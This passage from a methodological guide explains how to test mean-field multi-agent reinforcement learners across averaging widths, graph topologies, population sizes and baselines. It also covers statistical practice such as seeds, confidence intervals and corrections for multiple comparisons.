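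Each agent in the small version must still have some agents outside its neighbourhood. On a circle of three, every agent neighbours both others, so the local mean is also the global mean. The diamond of four workers is the smallest circle that avoids this, and it was enough to show a difference between totals of 12 and 13.

If the agents are interchangeable, an exact solution may be possible even at full size. A hundred agents with three actions have 5,151 configurations. The Organization domain's five levels of financial health raise this to 25,755 combinations, few enough for dynamic programming on an ordinary computer. The bonus for the previous step's rewards needs no extra state, because one can discount it and credit it to the step that earned it. This solution uses financial health, which the agents can't observe directly, so it gives an upper limit on what they can earn.

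If the policy falls short of the optimum on the small instance, the cause is much easier to find there than with 100 agents. A policy that reaches the optimum may still have problems in larger populations.

### Step 3: Retrain with wider averages

Researchers can retrain the learner with a mean over direct neighbours, over agents within two links, and over all agents. The critic's input length stays the same, so all versions can use the same network. They should also use the same true reward and training budget.

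If the score rises as the average widens, missing agents were probably the cause. Adding versions with counts turns this into the two-by-two experiment described earlier. If the score falls, the reward is probably local and the wider mean hides what the neighbours did, as in the right-hand column of the table. Using both a near and a far average may then work better than using either alone. If all the scores are equally low, the neighbourhood is probably not the cause.

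When agents get the wider average by communicating, the number of communication rounds and the reliability of the messages also matter. *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control* includes experiments on both. A policy that will run on physical robots should pass the same tests with some messages missing.

### Step 4: Keep the task and change the topology

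He and colleagues could compare all five topologies against a single optimum because their rewards do not depend on the graph. In many real tasks, the graph also determines who affects whom. Changing the graph then changes the optimum, so each topology needs its own reference value from step 2, or at least its own baselines.

A further test rewires the graph at random while keeping each agent's number of neighbours fixed. If the policy's score stays the same, how many neighbours each agent has matters more than which agents are linked.

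Experimenters should fix the topologies before training, because a selective choice can change the conclusion. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, showed this effect for the choice of maps, using published results from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of simulated battles. Over 14 maps, the QMIX algorithm clearly beat value-decomposition networks. On a plausible selection of six maps, two each of easy, medium and hard, the difference in final performance disappeared and value-decomposition networks learned faster. Similarly, testing mean-field learners in the Organization domain only on the fully connected topology would have shown no loss.

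### Step 5: Increase the population

One test is whether the gap between the policy and the optimum, divided by the number of agents, shrinks as the population grows. On the circle in the Organization domain, the gap was 17.8 per agent with 27 agents and 19.5 with 100. An error proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, the rate in the more favourable bounds of Yardim and colleagues, would have fallen to about 9.2. A gap that doesn't shrink suggests a lasting mismatch, such as missing agents, rather than the random variation of a small population.

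It helps to run two series of tests with increasing population sizes, one with a fixed number of neighbours per agent and one where that number grows with the population. If the gap shrinks only in the second series, the neighbourhoods are too small for the mean-field approximation to be accurate.

Everything else should stay the same. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) separately varied the number of agents, the number of tasks and the size of the map in a simulated task-allocation problem, and found that each affected coordination differently. A larger population may also need more exploration, so if the gap grows, the largest population should be trained for several times as long before the growth is attributed to the average.

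### Step 6: Compare with other learners

Each baseline answers a different question.

| Baseline | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Random actions | Whether the agents learned anything |
| The best fixed rule, such as always choosing *balance* | Whether learning was worthwhile |
| Independent learners | Whether information about other agents helps |
| The same learner with a mean action from a random earlier step | Whether the content of the mean helps, or only the larger network |
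| A learner with counts for the whole population | Whether the local mean lacks useful information |
| A centralised learner on a small instance | Whether learning joint actions helps |

The learner with the wrong mean action also tests the benchmark. If a learner does equally well with irrelevant means, the task can't show whether averaging works. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) cites an earlier finding that agents can solve many SMAC maps while ignoring their local observations.

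A centralised learner doesn't necessarily set an upper limit on performance. Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, compared independent and centralised Q-learning in a game with two predators and two prey. The centralised predators took up to 18 steps longer to make their captures. Choosing the best joint action, instead of averaging over the partner's possible actions, cut capture time by 42 per cent in one setting on a 5 × 5 grid but made capture 6 to 15 per cent slower on an 8 × 8 grid.

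Lack of experience is a likely reason. After the same 200,000 episodes on the larger grid, in 87 to 94 per cent of visits to a state, the action that the centralised learners rated best was one they had never tried. The tie-breaking rule could then decide which method won. In the usual code, independent learners take the first of several equally rated actions and centralised learners pick one at random. With that code, teams of independent learners had shorter capture times in five of six settings. When both picked at random, the centralised learners had shorter times in five of six. Both methods had passed the test against random opponents, so that test alone is not enough. For a table-based learner, one should also record how often its top-rated action is one it has never tried.

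### Finding the cause of a low score

A low score can come from an uninformative average, unstable learning or a poor equilibrium. These causes typically leave different patterns, though more than one can be present.

| Test | Uninformative average | Unstable learning | Poor equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance left in step 1, apart from noise | High | Can be low | Can be low |
| Scores late in training | Often steady | Keep changing | Steady, sometimes at different levels in different runs |
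| Retrain one agent while the others stay frozen | Little gain with the same inputs | Often a clear gain | No gain |
| Restart training from the optimal policy | May drift away | Drifts away or oscillates | Stays there |
| First thing to try | A wider or separate average | A lower learning rate, or averaging over time | More exploration, or different starting policies |

The six-agent task shows why retraining one agent isn't enough to establish that a policy is good. If zero, one, five or six agents choose 1, the team earns nothing, and no agent can change that alone. Of the 64 joint actions, 34 are Nash equilibria, and 14 of those earn nothing. Restarting from three agents that choose 1 would show whether the learner can keep a good policy that it failed to find.

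Retraining that stops too early can also miss a possible gain. In one test, Atif and colleagues trained new prey against frozen predators. On the small grid with unlimited stamina, the new prey avoided capture for 11 to 47 steps longer than the original prey, so those predators were clearly exploitable. In the other settings, the new prey were still improving when training stopped, so the result was inconclusive.

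*Bench-MFG* (Magnino, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides games with fully connected populations where one can see these patterns before testing a new system. In one game, agents choose between two beach bars and prefer the crowded one, which gives exactly two equilibria for suitable settings. Another, based on rock, paper, scissors, can make learning cycle. The suite measures exploitability, which can't distinguish a good equilibrium from a poor one.

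The total reward can also fail to show how a team behaves. Cardei and colleagues found policies with nearly identical returns but substantial differences in coordination. An easy measure to add is the number of agents that choose each action, as suggested earlier for the Organization domain.

### Runs, intervals and tuning

Running more test episodes is enough to judge a single trained policy more precisely. If the six-agent team earns its reward in 70 per cent of 32 episodes, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 16 percentage points either way. With 320 episodes, it is about 5 points. But these episodes give no information about what another training run would produce, so judging the training method requires several runs with different random seeds.

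Few published comparisons have used enough runs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites work by Agarwal and colleagues on a set of Atari games, where comparing averages from five runs per game produced false positives more than half the time. A third of the 75 papers on cooperative learning that Gorsane and colleagues examined gave no proper measure of uncertainty.

Their protocol is a good starting point:

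- Train each algorithm ten times, and test it on 32 episodes every 10,000 steps.
- Train for 2 million steps if the algorithm reuses old experience, and for 20 million if it doesn't.
- Test the best policy from training again on 320 new episodes. This matters because the highest score during training is partly luck.
- Give every algorithm, including the baselines, the same computing budget for tuning.
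- Report 95 per cent confidence intervals, and publish the code, settings and raw results.

The protocol combines results from several tasks using the *interquartile mean*, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the scores. This makes comparisons between algorithms more reliable, but it can hide the failures that matter most to anyone who has to rely on the system. If two of ten runs on a topology collapse, the interquartile mean ignores both. An ordinary mean can also mislead when there are several equilibria. If five runs score 1 and five score 0, the mean is 0.5, which no run achieved. It is therefore worth showing the score of every run.

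The protocol also rescales scores so that the best algorithm in the comparison gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The rescaled scores therefore don't show whether all the algorithms miss the optimum. If step 2 has provided the optimum, it is a better reference than the best algorithm's score.

Using the same seeds for each method allows a paired test, which removes differences due to the starting conditions. Five pairs are too few for a convincing signed-rank test, but ten can give a two-sided p-value as low as 0.002. Testing five topologies at five population sizes makes 25 comparisons, so Holm's correction requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.002. Ten pairs can barely meet this threshold, and only if the same method does better in all ten.

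### Environments and code

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a method can look strong because of a particular map, number of agents, reward design, implementation detail or seed. It describes three widely used tools. PettingZoo gives many environments a common interface, which makes them easier to use but doesn't ensure that comparisons are valid. SMACv2 generates new battle scenarios, so agents can't succeed by memorising a few maps. BenchMARL standardises training and evaluation, though the user still has to choose suitable tasks.

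*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) comes with PyMARLzoo+, an open collection of algorithms and cooperative tasks. In the paper's experiments, newer methods sometimes did worse than standard ones, so the standard ones are worth including as baselines. The rliable library calculates the interquartile mean and its confidence interval. Cardei and colleagues have published code for their coordination measures, and Bench-MFG is also open.

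A topology sweep needs a task in which the graph can change while the rewards stay the same. The six-agent task takes only a few lines of code and has both a global and a local reward version. The Ising model adds a larger task with a local reward, and the reconstructed Organization payoffs add a larger task with a global reward. All three can use PettingZoo's interface, so the same learners can run on each.
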